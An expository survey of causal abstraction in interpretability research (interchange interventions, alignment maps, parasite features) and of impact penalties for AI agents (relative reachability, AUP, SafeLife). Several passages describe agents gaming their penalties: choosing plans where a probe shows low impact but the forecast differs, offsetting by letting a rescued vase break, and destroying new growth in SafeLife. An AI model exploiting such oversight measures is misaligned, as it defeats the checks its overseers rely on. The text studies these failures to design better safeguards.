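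Example 5.4 of *Approximate Causal Abstraction* bears on whether an approximate abstraction always splits into an exact abstraction and an approximation. It shows that there may be no exact macro-model even when each macro-variable has its own group. In an office version, Ann passes a yes-or-no message to Bob, who passes it to Carol. The macro-model treats Ann and Carol as the head office and Bob as the branch. Changing Ann's message changes Bob's, so the head office affects the branch, but changing Bob's message changes Carol's, so the branch also affects the head office. An exact macro-model would need arrows in both directions, and the paper's definitions exclude causal cycles. Every permitted macro-model with these groups therefore has some error, whatever its equations.

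We can always split in the other order if the groups are separate. By Theorem 5.6, there is then a modified micro-model M′_L that has the same variables as M_L and has M_H as an exact abstraction. In the paper's macro-model, everyone at the head office gets the original message, and the branch gets Ann's version. That macro-model exactly describes an office in which Carol hears the original message directly instead of through Bob.

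The theorem doesn't limit how far M′_L is from M_L. In a finite model, every macro-model with compatible variables and interventions is an approximate abstraction for some α, which may be large. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the macro-model is exactly right about some system, which may be very different from the real one. For maps without separate groups, the paper gives an example where even this guarantee fails.

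### Testing the measures on simulated systems

Nobody can try every intervention on a large system in every context, so researchers have to estimate the error from a sample. Méloux and colleagues tested whether such estimates can distinguish good macro-models from bad ones. They built a benchmark of ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a network of fly genes, a small transformer (a type of neural network) and the MOS 6502 processor. Each system has an accepted macro-model and several broken versions of it. For example, one broken macro-model of an adding circuit uses OR where the circuit uses XOR.

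They compared over thirty measures, from simple prediction error to measures based on interventions. After seeing the scores, they decided that a good measure should score valid macro-models at 0.10 or below and invalid ones at 0.15 or above, on a scale from 0 to 1. Measures based on causal abstraction separated valid from invalid models best and applied to the most systems.

The paper's own measure, the causal abstraction error, works as follows:

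1. Sample a macro-intervention and one of the micro-interventions that implement it. Alternatively, sample a micro-intervention and translate it.
2. In some of the samples, also disturb the micro-variables that τ ignores.
3. Run both models and measure the distance between the macro-model's forecast and the coarse-grained true outcome.
4. Average the distances.

The second step tests the macro-model's implicit assumption that changing the variables it leaves out has no effect on the variables it keeps.

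Méloux and colleagues then constructed six failures that are hard or impossible to detect without intervening. In one, the real system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the macro-model has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, so the error shows up only if someone observes or sets m. In another, a backup route through two ignored variables, a and b, turns the output on whenever exactly one of them is 1.

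The causal abstraction error detected all six failures in 100 runs of each. Without the second step, it missed the backup route and another failure that involved an ignored variable. Interchange intervention accuracy, a measure designed for neural networks, detected only two of the six.

In most of the systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough to distinguish the valid macro-model from a broken one almost every time. The gas needed more because its simulations are noisier. But most of the broken models fail often, and rarer errors take more samples to find. If a macro-model is wrong for a fraction p of the sampled interventions, the chance of seeing no error in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, so for small p we need about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Thirty samples without an error therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly 10%, and an error that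 occurs once in a million interventions would take about three million samples to find.

Méloux and colleagues confirmed this scaling with transformers that rank the numbers in a list. Their wrong macro-model fails only if the first number is the smallest, which happens with probability 1/ℓ in a list of length ℓ. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to ℓ, as they had predicted, and didn't otherwise depend on the size of the transformer. Sampling can therefore estimate an average error with fairly few interventions, but it can't establish a worst-case bound.

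The gas simulation shows how much the error depends on the range of contexts. The micro-model has 128 interacting particles. One macro-model is the ideal gas law, and another is the Van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size of the particles and their attraction to each other. At low density, the errors were:

| Prediction | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| pressure from volume and temperature | 0.023 | 0.014 |
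| volume from pressure and temperature | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| temperature from pressure and volume | 0.028 | 0.044 |

The paper describes the Van der Waals equation as slightly better in most conditions, but at low density it is better for only one of the three predictions. Each figure comes from just 10 samples. The equation's advantage is clearer at intermediate densities, where its pressure error stayed below 0.05 up to a higher density. At nine times the original density and above, both models' errors were close to 1. An error measured in one range of conditions can therefore be badly misleading in another.

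The gas test also doesn't check whether different particle arrangements with the same volume and temperature have the same effect, which earlier examples suggest is the hardest part. The simulator outputs pressure, volume and temperature directly, τ leaves these three numbers unchanged, and the test never sets individual particles. Most of the ten systems also have no ignored variables to disturb. The paper lists the gene network and a logic circuit as exceptions, but according to its detailed description, the logic circuit has none either.

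Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that all their macro-models are deterministic and that their study does not cover comparisons that match outside factors between the two levels. We would need such comparisons to detect the missing arrow in the alarm model. Their measure takes τ as given, so a modeller could make a poor macro-model pass the test by contriving a complicated enough τ.

### Learning macro-models from data

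An error measure can also be used to learn an abstraction. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) looks for an abstraction whose worst-case error over interventions is zero. It compares distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, so it too would fail to detect the alarm's missing arrow. According to Saulus and colleagues, this method and several others need information about both levels, so someone must already have a candidate macro-model.

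Saulus and colleagues want to learn the macro-model from micro-data alone. To use their theorem that the model over the hidden factors is a uniform transformation, they first have to find those factors.

Data alone don't generally determine the factors, since we could split one factor into two without changing any micro-variable. Saulus and colleagues therefore assume that every factor has anchors, meaning at least one micro-variable that affects that factor and no other, and at least one that is affected by that factor and no other. The graph over the micro-variables then determines how they connect to the factors, apart from the order in which we list the factors. If each factor is a linear function of its inputs, we can recover its values except for their scale and zero point, which is how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ. Otherwise, the data may fit any one-to-one relabelling of its values.

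The learning method searches for a graph and equations that make the data likely, while requiring anchors and forbidding causal cycles. Saulus and colleagues prove that the average abstraction error shrinks in proportion as the fit improves, provided that small changes to the learned equations' inputs change their outputs at most proportionally. This error is averaged over a chosen distribution of interventions and contexts, so the result does not bound the worst-case error.

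In simulations where at least one set of equations was linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Much of that correlation could come from finding mixtures of the true factors rather than the factors themselves. When the researchers deliberately mixed the true or learned factors together, the correlations were still between 0.58 and 0.70 in the settings they reported. The method did clearly better than the mixed factors in some settings, reaching 0.93 with 64 variables and no noise, but in one setting with 16 variables it reached only 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the mixed factors.

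They also tried the method on five small neural networks trained to recognize numbers divisible by 6. A person would check whether the number is divisible by both 2 and 3. The method learned three factors from the activity of 96 neurons, and one of them had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships, the best matches scored 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3. Irrelevant properties, such as divisibility by 7, scored at most 0.14.

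The weak match for 3 is hard to interpret. The method may have missed a factor, or the networks may use a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million, the range they were trained on. The method also requires the number of factors as an input.

*Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2024) takes a narrower approach. Saulus and colleagues describe it as starting from a known variable of interest and learning a macro-model of what affects it. This makes the search easier, but the macro-model may leave out details that matter only for other outcomes.

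Correlations like those in the divisibility experiment show that a learned factor resembles a familiar concept, but they don't measure abstraction error. Measuring it requires changing the factor inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the macro-model predicts. Saulus and colleagues leave such experiments to future work.

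## Interchange interventions: testing an abstraction by swapping internal values

Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, called the base, and overwrite part of its internal activity with what the same part computed for another input, called the source. They then compare the new output with the macro-model's prediction. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this operation, which some of them had introduced a year earlier, into a general test for constructive abstraction.

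### Swapping a partial sum

Their simplest example is a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b, stores S at some location L, and then adds c. Take the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). The test has three steps:

1. Run the network on the source and record the activations at L. If the hypothesis is right, they represent 9.
2. Run the network on the base, which normally gives 6, but overwrite L with the recorded activations.
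3. Make the same change in the macro-model. S becomes 9, so the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

The network passes if it also outputs 12. In general, write N(x; L ← x′) for the network's output on base x when L has the value it takes under source x′, and H(x; S ← x′) for the macro-model's output after the matching swap. The hypothesis requires

N(x; L ← x′) = H(x; S ← x′) for every base x and every source x′

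A single swap is weak evidence that L stores a + b. Here each source digit is 3 higher than the matching base digit, so a network that stored b + c or a + c at L would also output 12. Using the source (4, 5, 9) distinguishes a + b from these alternatives, because a network that stores a + b still outputs 12 while the other two output 15. A computer can check all million ordered pairs of the 1,000 possible inputs. The full test also swaps the location that holds c.

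Swapping can also expose information that a network holds but doesn't use. Researchers often look for a concept with a probe, a small model trained to read the concept from the activations. In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues describe an adding network with three hidden neurons, which hold a + b, a + b + c, and c. The output copies only the second neuron. A probe can read a + b perfectly from the first neuron, but overwriting that neuron leaves the output unchanged at 6.

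### Several sources, nested swaps and rotated directions

The test can also use several sources at once. If we take S from (4, 5, 6) and c from (7, 8, 9), the network should output 9 + 9 = 18, whatever the base. This checks that the two locations can be set independently.

A source run can itself contain a swap, which makes the interchange recursive. Suppose a network adds four numbers by computing S₁ = a + b, then S₂ = S₁ + c, then S₂ + d. If it runs on (5, 5, 5, 5) with S₁ taken from its run on (9, 9, 0, 0), S₂ is 18 + 5 = 23. Putting this S₂ into the run on the base input (1, 2, 3, 4) should give 23 + 4 = 27. Geiger and colleagues show that path patching, a common technique for testing one route through a network, is a recursive interchange.

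Often no neuron or group of neurons holds a concept by itself. In another of their examples, a network determines whether two bits, X₁ and X₂, are both 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the bits in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees:

Y₁ = 0.94X₁ + 0.34X₂
Y₂ = −0.34X₁ + 0.94X₂

The output neuron undoes the rotation, adds the bits and checks whether the total is 2. If the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 1), swapping in the source's X₂ should produce the bits (1, 1) and the output 1. If we overwrite neuron Y₂ instead, both neurons are at 0.94, the total after undoing the rotation is 1.77, and the output is 0. The swap works if we undo the rotation, replace the second bit, and rotate back. The neurons are then at 1.28 and 0.60, the total is 2, and the output is 1.

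This is a distributed interchange intervention, and the function that changes the coordinates is the alignment map. It must be reversible, so that every change in the new coordinates corresponds to a change in the activations. Nobody knows the right map for a real network in advance, so distributed alignment search learns it. The researcher decides how many of the new coordinates to assign to each macro-variable. Gradient descent then adjusts the map, but not the network's weights, to make the network's outputs after swaps match the macro-model's as closely as possible.

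The assignment of coordinates to macro-variables matters because two models can agree under all corresponding interventions without anyone knowing where the detailed model represents each macro-variable (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, 2026). A constructive abstraction has to specify where, by assigning each macro-variable a separate group of micro-variables. In distributed alignment search, these groups consist of directions instead of neurons.

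### Scoring the swaps

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the macro-model give the same output. It is a special case of approximate abstraction. If the distance between two outcomes is 0 when their outputs match and 1 otherwise, the average error over the sampled swaps is one minus the accuracy. If the base and source are always the same input, the accuracy is the share of inputs on which the network and the macro-model give the same output.

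A high score is weak evidence for an abstraction if few swaps should change the output. In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The macro-model computes whether each pair matches, then whether those two results are the same. Suppose the first pair matches in only 10% of inputs. The base and source then differ on whether it matches in 18% of swaps (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and only those swaps should change the output. If a network solves the task, overwriting a location that has no effect on its output therefore scores 82%.

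In their 2021 case study, Geiger and colleagues therefore tracked separately the swaps that change the macro-model's output. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither, using pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The macro-model is a tree that works out how matching phrases relate and combines the results. A network based on the language model BERT got 88.5% of test examples right, while a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network, got 46.3%. Both had scored above 99% in training.

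For each phrase in the tree, the researchers took 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and ran all one million swaps between them at each candidate location. They did not expect every swap to succeed, so they looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap succeeded in both directions and at least one changed the output. For almost every phrase, BERT had a set containing a significant share of the examples, while the LSTM's sets were much smaller. Probes detected the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location, but swaps succeeded at only a few.

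This is good evidence that BERT partly follows the tree, but not that it learned the tree unaided. The training data included labels for the relations between smaller phrases, which are the values of the macro-variables. Without these labels, BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.5%. The researchers also chose each set of examples because it passed the swap test, so finding out whether a new example belongs in a set would take more swaps.

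### If the alignment map can be anything

Most researchers use rotations or other linear maps, but nothing in the definition of abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, a network that solves a task passes the test for any algorithm that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
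- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. For example, the paper proves that transformers with random starting weights almost surely satisfy the second condition if we ignore rounding.

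The adding network illustrates the proof. Its activations identify the input, so an alignment map can re-encode them so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. The coordinate assigned to S then determines a + b, whether or not the network ever computes a + b. Swapping that coordinate from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) creates a hybrid that no input produces, with one coordinate encoding (4, 5, 6) and the rest encoding (1, 2, 3). The map can translate this hybrid back into any activations, including some that make the network output 12, as the macro-model does. If the map does this for every hybrid, it becomes a lookup table of the macro-model's answers, and the network passes the test even if it adds the digits in a different order.

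Sutter and colleagues then tested whether gradient descent finds such maps in practice. For the hierarchical equality task, they used a small network with three hidden layers. With linear maps, swap accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer holds the two intermediate results there in a usable form. With flexible nonlinear maps, the drop disappeared. In networks with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80% in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

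They also used four of the smaller Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The macro-model has one internal variable, recording whether the giver is the first or second person named. Swapping it should change the answer to the other name. Nonlinear maps achieved 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training.

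The untrained models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover these results. It also proves only that a suitable map exists, and the search for one sometimes fails. For example, the score stayed near 50% with every kind of map for an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one step. The researchers suspect that their maps weren't flexible enough.

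A flexible map can also hide the difference between two algorithms. A third task had the form "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)". The two formulas correspond to algorithms with different internal variables. With linear maps, the second algorithm scored higher, particularly in later layers, but with nonlinear maps both scored almost perfectly.

### Restricting the map

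The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. On the name task, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the accuracy of the largest model tested, as we would expect if the test measures what the model has learned. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that no pretrained large language model was then known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly, although researchers had found such representations in small recurrent networks. It treats the choice of map as part of the wider question of which operations on a network should count as evidence that the network implements an algorithm.

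Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively persuasive but say they can't formally justify that intuition. If we assume linearity to run the test, we can't use the test to check that assumption. A variable that the network represents nonlinearly would fail the test.

Linear maps can also pass for the wrong reason. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a competent English model with one extra neuron, G, which records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. In their example, G is −1 for "the man next to the counter" and 1 for "the woman next to the counter". Another neuron, V, makes the next verb plural when V is positive. V is −0.5 in both cases because both subjects are singular and gender doesn't affect the verb.

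The alignment map could instead replace G and V with their sum and difference, which is a rotation apart from scale. The sum is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. If we put the woman's sum into the man's sentence and keep the difference at −0.5, G becomes 0 and V becomes 0.5, so the verb becomes plural. The opposite swap leaves the verb singular. Only the map links gender to verbs, but these swaps make the model appear to have a variable that makes verbs plural after feminine subjects.

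The 2026 paper calls this a parasite feature and proves that it can arise under fairly general conditions. The network must have one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that steers the output. If the groups are tight and far enough apart, some reversible linear map combines the two directions and passes the test. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

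The researchers found the gender example in a real model, Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a free linear map on only two coordinates. They also found a less artificial case in Llama 3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. A natural hypothesis is that the model has a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying that variable's value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The slightly more flexible map found this variable after rotations alone had failed.

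Sutter and colleagues also removed the two coordinates found with the map, and accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't use those two coordinates, but it isn't proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The other check was to set the two coordinates to many different values and record the output each time. For a genuine feature, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, the values that occur naturally for plural subjects also produced plural verbs. For the carry, the naturally occurring values all lay in a region where changing them did not affect the output. The answer changed by 10 only when a swap pushed the activations out of that region, along a direction unrelated to whether there was a carry.

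In 2024, Makelov and others had described a narrower version of the problem, in which the first direction has no effect on the output at all. Wu and others replied that a genuine feature can also overlap with directions that have no effect, so a swap isn't misleading just because it uses one. This reply doesn't seem to resolve the gender example, because a competent English model doesn't choose verbs by gender, whichever directions we use to describe it.

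### Testing on new material

Another reply to the 2025 theorem is that a lookup table shouldn't work on inputs it has never seen. In the main experiments with Pythia, the test sentences were new but the names in them were not, and Sutter and colleagues found a map that worked even for the untrained model. When they used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find one. For the trained model, which had learned the task, the nonlinear map remained perfect and the linear map scored reasonably well.

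This is a useful control, but it doesn't solve the problem of parasite features. The maps for gender and for the carry also worked on held-out examples, because they rely on directions that separate new inputs as well as old ones. A careful researcher would keep the map simple, test it on new inputs, repeat the search on an untrained network, and check whether removing the supposed variable harms the network's performance.

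### What swapping doesn't test

An interchange intervention sets a location only to values that it takes for some input. In the adding network, a + b runs from 0 to 18, so swaps can't test what happens when the activations at L represent 19 or no recognizable value. Geiger and colleagues leave τ undefined for such activations. An algorithm can therefore pass every swap without being a strong abstraction, because a strong abstraction must cover every value of its variables.

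Swaps produce combinations that never occur naturally, such as a partial sum of 9 with the base (1, 2, 3). These combinations make the test informative, because we can't tell from a network's ordinary behaviour which of its internal values matter. But they can also activate a route that the network doesn't normally use, which makes parasite features possible.

Interchange intervention accuracy also looks only at the final output, and it missed most of the failures that Méloux and colleagues constructed.

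Finally, most studies can test only a sample of the possible swaps, so they can miss rare failures. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for the hierarchical equality task with three possible shapes. This version of the task has 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 swaps for each intermediate variable and 531,441 for both together, few enough for a computer to run them all. The test set in the BERT study had 10,000 examples, so an exhaustive test would take 100 million swaps at every location.

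### Checking the world model behind an impact penalty

Suppose an agent plans with a learned world model, a network that forecasts the effects of the agent's actions. The agent needs to compute the penalty's macro-variables, and a designer could train a probe to read them from the network's activations. But a probe can read a value that the network doesn't use in its forecast, as in the adding network with the unused neuron. Interchange interventions can check whether the world model uses the macro-variables to make its forecasts.

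For example, suppose an agent controls the gates of a reservoir, with a penalty on changes in the water level. In the macro-model, the town downstream floods if the level exceeds 50 metres. The level reaches 45 metres under the base plan and 55 under the source plan. If we run the world model on the base plan but swap in the source plan's water level, it should forecast a flood. If it still forecasts no flood, the supposed water level doesn't determine the forecast. The network may be predicting floods directly from the rainfall and the gate settings.

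The agent's task reward depends on the forecast, while its penalty depends on the probe. If the two can diverge, the agent may select a plan for which the network forecasts a large change in the water's effects but the probe shows almost no change in the water level. The probe's accuracy on ordinary plans doesn't rule this out.

The designer should therefore choose swaps from the plans the agent is likely to consider, especially those with high reward and a low penalty, and run new swaps if training changes the agent or the world model. A random sample of plans may contain none of the cases that optimization finds. The designer must also check for parasite features, since a map that links an unused water-level signal to the flood forecast would also pass the swap test.

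A world model that fails the test with a linear map might still represent the water level in another form or elsewhere in the network. If it passes, that is evidence about how the network computes, but the network may still be wrong about the reservoir. For example, a world model could compute its forecasts from total cholesterol and pass every swap, yet forecast wrongly for patients on the two diets.

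## Impact penalties that measure change on coarse variables

The water level is the obvious variable to penalize for the reservoir agent, but an agent that can affect many parts of the world has no such obvious variable, so its designer has to choose the coarse variables. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and each amounts to a choice of τ.

### Why a penalty can't count particles

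A penalty that counts disturbed particles can't distinguish making tea from causing a catastrophe, because every action disturbs particles everywhere. *Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, adds that if every action incurs the maximum penalty, the penalty doesn't affect which action the agent chooses.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for making tea carefully and 1.1 points for a faster method that wrecks the kitchen. Doing nothing earns 0 points and, as the baseline, has no penalty. Both methods affect all N particles within the robot's reach, so both receive a penalty of λN. No value of λ makes the robot choose the careful method. It wrecks the kitchen if λN is below 1.1 and does nothing if λN is above 1.1.

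Adding up how far things move would separate the two methods, but it would give absurd results in other cases. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, discuss an AI whose actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that the planets' orbits will shift noticeably within a billion years. A penalty on displaced mass would treat killing everyone on Earth as trivial by comparison. Measuring large objects instead of particles doesn't help, because planets are large objects. The designer has to choose variables that people care about.

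Choosing the coarse variables reintroduces human values, which partly defeats the purpose of an impact penalty. As Arbital explains, the hope was that "have fewer side effects" would be simpler to specify than a list of everything people value.

Lindner and colleagues point out that an advanced agent might also switch from the designer's variables to finer features because they improve its predictions. A penalty that worked in training, when the agent's model linked each action to only a few effects, could then reach its maximum for every action.

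Naiff and Goel divide the design of an impact penalty into three problems. The baseline problem is choosing which world to compare with. The impact measure problem is deciding which differences from that world should count and by how much, which includes choosing τ. The world model problem is how the agent predicts its effects when some are too chaotic to foresee. The conditions of causal abstraction are most relevant to the world model problem because they concern forecasts.

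### Many measurements, with and without the agent

Armstrong and Levinstein would use millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Let V be the list of all their values, X the event that the AI is switched on, and u its score on the task. The AI then maximizes u − μR, where μ is a weight and

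R = max over v of | P(V = v given X) − P(V = v given not X) |

Another reason to coarse-grain is that a complete description of a world includes whether the AI is running. Every exact world therefore has probability zero either given X or given not X, so comparing exact worlds would always show a total difference. The comparison only makes sense between groups of worlds that agree on V.

R can be close to 0 even when the AI fixes most of the measurements, and this weakness gets worse as the designer adds more. Suppose there are 20 independent measurements, each equally likely to be high or low. Every combination has a probability of about one in a million. If the AI fixes ten of the measurements, each combination that remains possible has a probability of about 0.001, so R is about 0.001. With a billion such measurements, the AI could fix all but 30 of them and R would be about one in a billion.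 R approaches 1 only if the AI makes a single combination almost certain.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that "softer" versions of the maximum could work. Total variation, for example, would be 1/2 as soon as the AI fixed one measurement.

Here τ sends each world to its list of measurements. Nobody checks this map. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that the variables don't need precise definitions. The "stock price" can be the signal on a particular wire, even in worlds where the exchange no longer exists. They rely instead on having so many varied measurements that no dangerous plan could leave them all undisturbed. Nobody checks the forecasts separately either, since the AI estimates R with its own probabilities.

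### Distances between features

A simpler design gives the agent a list of features, Φ(s), that describe each state s, and penalizes the distance between the actual features and those of the baseline state. In 2022, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, proved that the total penalty in their version depends only on the agent's final impact. In Naiff and Goel's notation, the penalty at each step is

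γ · d( Φ(s_{t+1}), Φ(b_{t+1}) ) − d( Φ(s_t), Φ(b_t) )

where b_t is the baseline state at time t and γ is a discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards and penalties count for less. The agent pays for the new distance and gets a refund for the old one. When we add up the steps, discounting each by γ^t, every distance except the last cancels against its own refund. If the agent starts at the baseline, the total is γ^T · d( Φ(s_T), Φ(b_T) ), where T is the final time.

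For example, a cleaning robot moves four chairs out of the way and then puts three back. If d counts misplaced chairs and γ = 0.9, the first penalty is 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6. The second is 0.9 × 1 − 4 = −3.1, or −2.79 after discounting. The total is 0.81, which is 0.9² times the number of chairs still out of place (one).

This is sensible for chairs, but it also leaves temporary harm unpenalized. If the robot blocks a fire exit all afternoon and clears it before the end, the total penalty is zero. *RLVP* (2026) instead rewards the outcome and penalizes harmful actions along the way. On tasks that required real shell commands, such as deleting files, this cut harmful actions roughly sixfold compared with rewarding the outcome alone. The success rate didn't measurably change, but the small model in this test rarely solved the tasks under either method.

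The designer supplies Φ, the map in a feature-distance penalty. Griffin and colleagues analyse how much a misspecified penalty can change the agent's best policy, which is different from testing whether states with similar features are also similar in their details.

### Which states the agent can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues wanted to avoid predefined features, which take a lot of human effort and probably won't scale to complex environments. Their relative reachability penalty measures how many options the agent has closed off. Let reach(x, y) be 1 if the agent can certainly get from state x to state y and 0 if it never can. (A discounted version also gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.) The distance of the current state s from the baseline state b is

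average over all states y of max( reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0 )

An earlier idea was to penalize the agent only for making the baseline state unreachable. That penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without further penalty. Relative reachability does distinguish these cases, but only slightly. With 100 vases, each intact or broken, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states. Breaking one vase makes half of them unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking k vases gives a penalty of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so the penalty for breaking all 100 is less than twice the penalty for breaking one.

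Without discounting, this penalty treats two states as equivalent if the agent can move back and forth between them. The agent therefore incurs no penalty for moving a vase to another shelf, or for locking someone in a room if it can unlock the door and the states don't record how long the person was inside.

The map thus depends on a list of states that someone has already drawn up. In a grid world, the list comes with the environment. In a description that includes every particle, the world practically never returns to an earlier state, so reachability can't distinguish a moved vase from a broken one. The designer therefore has to supply a coarse list of states, and the method has no step for checking it.

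### Which goals the agent can still achieve

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) measures impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post that set out the idea, rejects definitions of impact based on particle positions or "a list of variables". Making one paperclip has a low impact because the agent can still do almost anything else afterwards, but turning the planet into paperclips has a high impact because it takes away that ability.

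Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use the formula

task reward − (λ/n) · sum over k of | Q_k(s, a) − Q_k(s, nothing) |

The designer chooses n auxiliary goals. Q_k(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect for goal k if it takes action a in state s and then pursues only that goal. Suppose the auxiliary goals are baking bread and growing tomatoes, each currently worth up to 10, and λ = 1. Using some flour might lower the first value to 9, for a penalty of 0.5. Burning down the kitchen lowers it to 0, for a penalty of 5. Seizing a neighbour's greenhouse might raise the second value to 30, for a penalty of 10, because the formula also penalizes gains in power.

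AUP still uses a coarse map. Naiff and Goel write it as a feature distance whose features are the Q-values. Two outcomes count as the same if they leave the agent equally able to achieve every auxiliary goal. If the goals are bread and tomatoes, the menu that raised a patient's risk of heart disease gets no penalty, because the patient's illness doesn't affect the agent's baking.

The original proposal was meant to avoid such gaps by covering every computable goal. It included a proof that an agent can't improve its prospects for its own goal without changing its prospects for at least one other. A practical system can learn only a few Q-values, and in most of the 2020 experiments the map produced just one.

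### Interference and offsetting

All these designs also need a baseline. An obvious choice is the world as it was when the agent started, but this gives the agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this interference with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. If the customer ate the sushi, the starting state would be irreversibly changed, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

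If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, the agent has no reason to touch the sushi, but this baseline creates a different problem. In another of their examples, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it over the edge. In the baseline world the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as impact. The agent collects its reward, puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break. They call this offsetting. A penalty that depends only on the final state encourages it, because restoring the baseline removes the whole penalty.

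The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing the agent's next action with doing nothing from now on. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe. But this baseline also removes good reasons to offset. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which will let the wind knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, for example if the agent is driving a car.

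A better abstraction doesn't solve these problems. An agent with a perfect model of every particle and a τ that discards nothing would still put the vase back, because it correctly forecasts that the vase breaks in the baseline world. These penalties measure distance from a reference world but, as Marklund and colleagues note, don't use that world as a standard for judging whether the agent did well or badly.

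### Experiments in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced SafeLife, an environment that tests agents on side effects that don't affect their reward. Cells on a grid live or die according to the rules of Conway's Game of Life, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. It earns nothing for the fragile green patterns nearby, and the side-effect score measures how much it disrupts them.

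This score is itself coarse. To compute it, the researchers continue the game for 1,000 steps from the end of the agent's run, and do the same for a game without the agent. In each case, they average how often each cell is alive, then they measure how far the living cells would have to move to turn one average into the other. If the agent only shifts the timing of a pattern that flips between two shapes, the averages stay the same and the score is zero.

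Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. When the task was to create patterns in levels without random elements, raising λ from 0 to 1 reduced green side effects from 0.35 to 0.21 of the maximum and task performance from 0.48 to 0.42. The penalty did much worse in levels with spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random. When the task there was to remove patterns, setting λ to 0.5 reduced green side effects only from 0.28 to 0.23, while disruption of the yellow patterns rose from 0.09, about what chance alone produces, to 0.91. As in the sushi problem, the agent was preventing changes it had not caused, destroying the new growth to keep the board as it had been at the start.

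Turner and colleagues then tested AUP with the stepwise baseline. Their agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress its view of 625 cells into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary goal. The results below compare AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects with AUP | Reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
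| create patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| remove patterns | about 75% | similar |
| create patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

In the three tasks without spawners, a penalty on the number of changed cells limited side effects about as well as AUP or better, partly because the side-effect score also counts changes to cells. However, the agent earned less reward with this penalty than with AUP, and when there were spawners it usually earned none.

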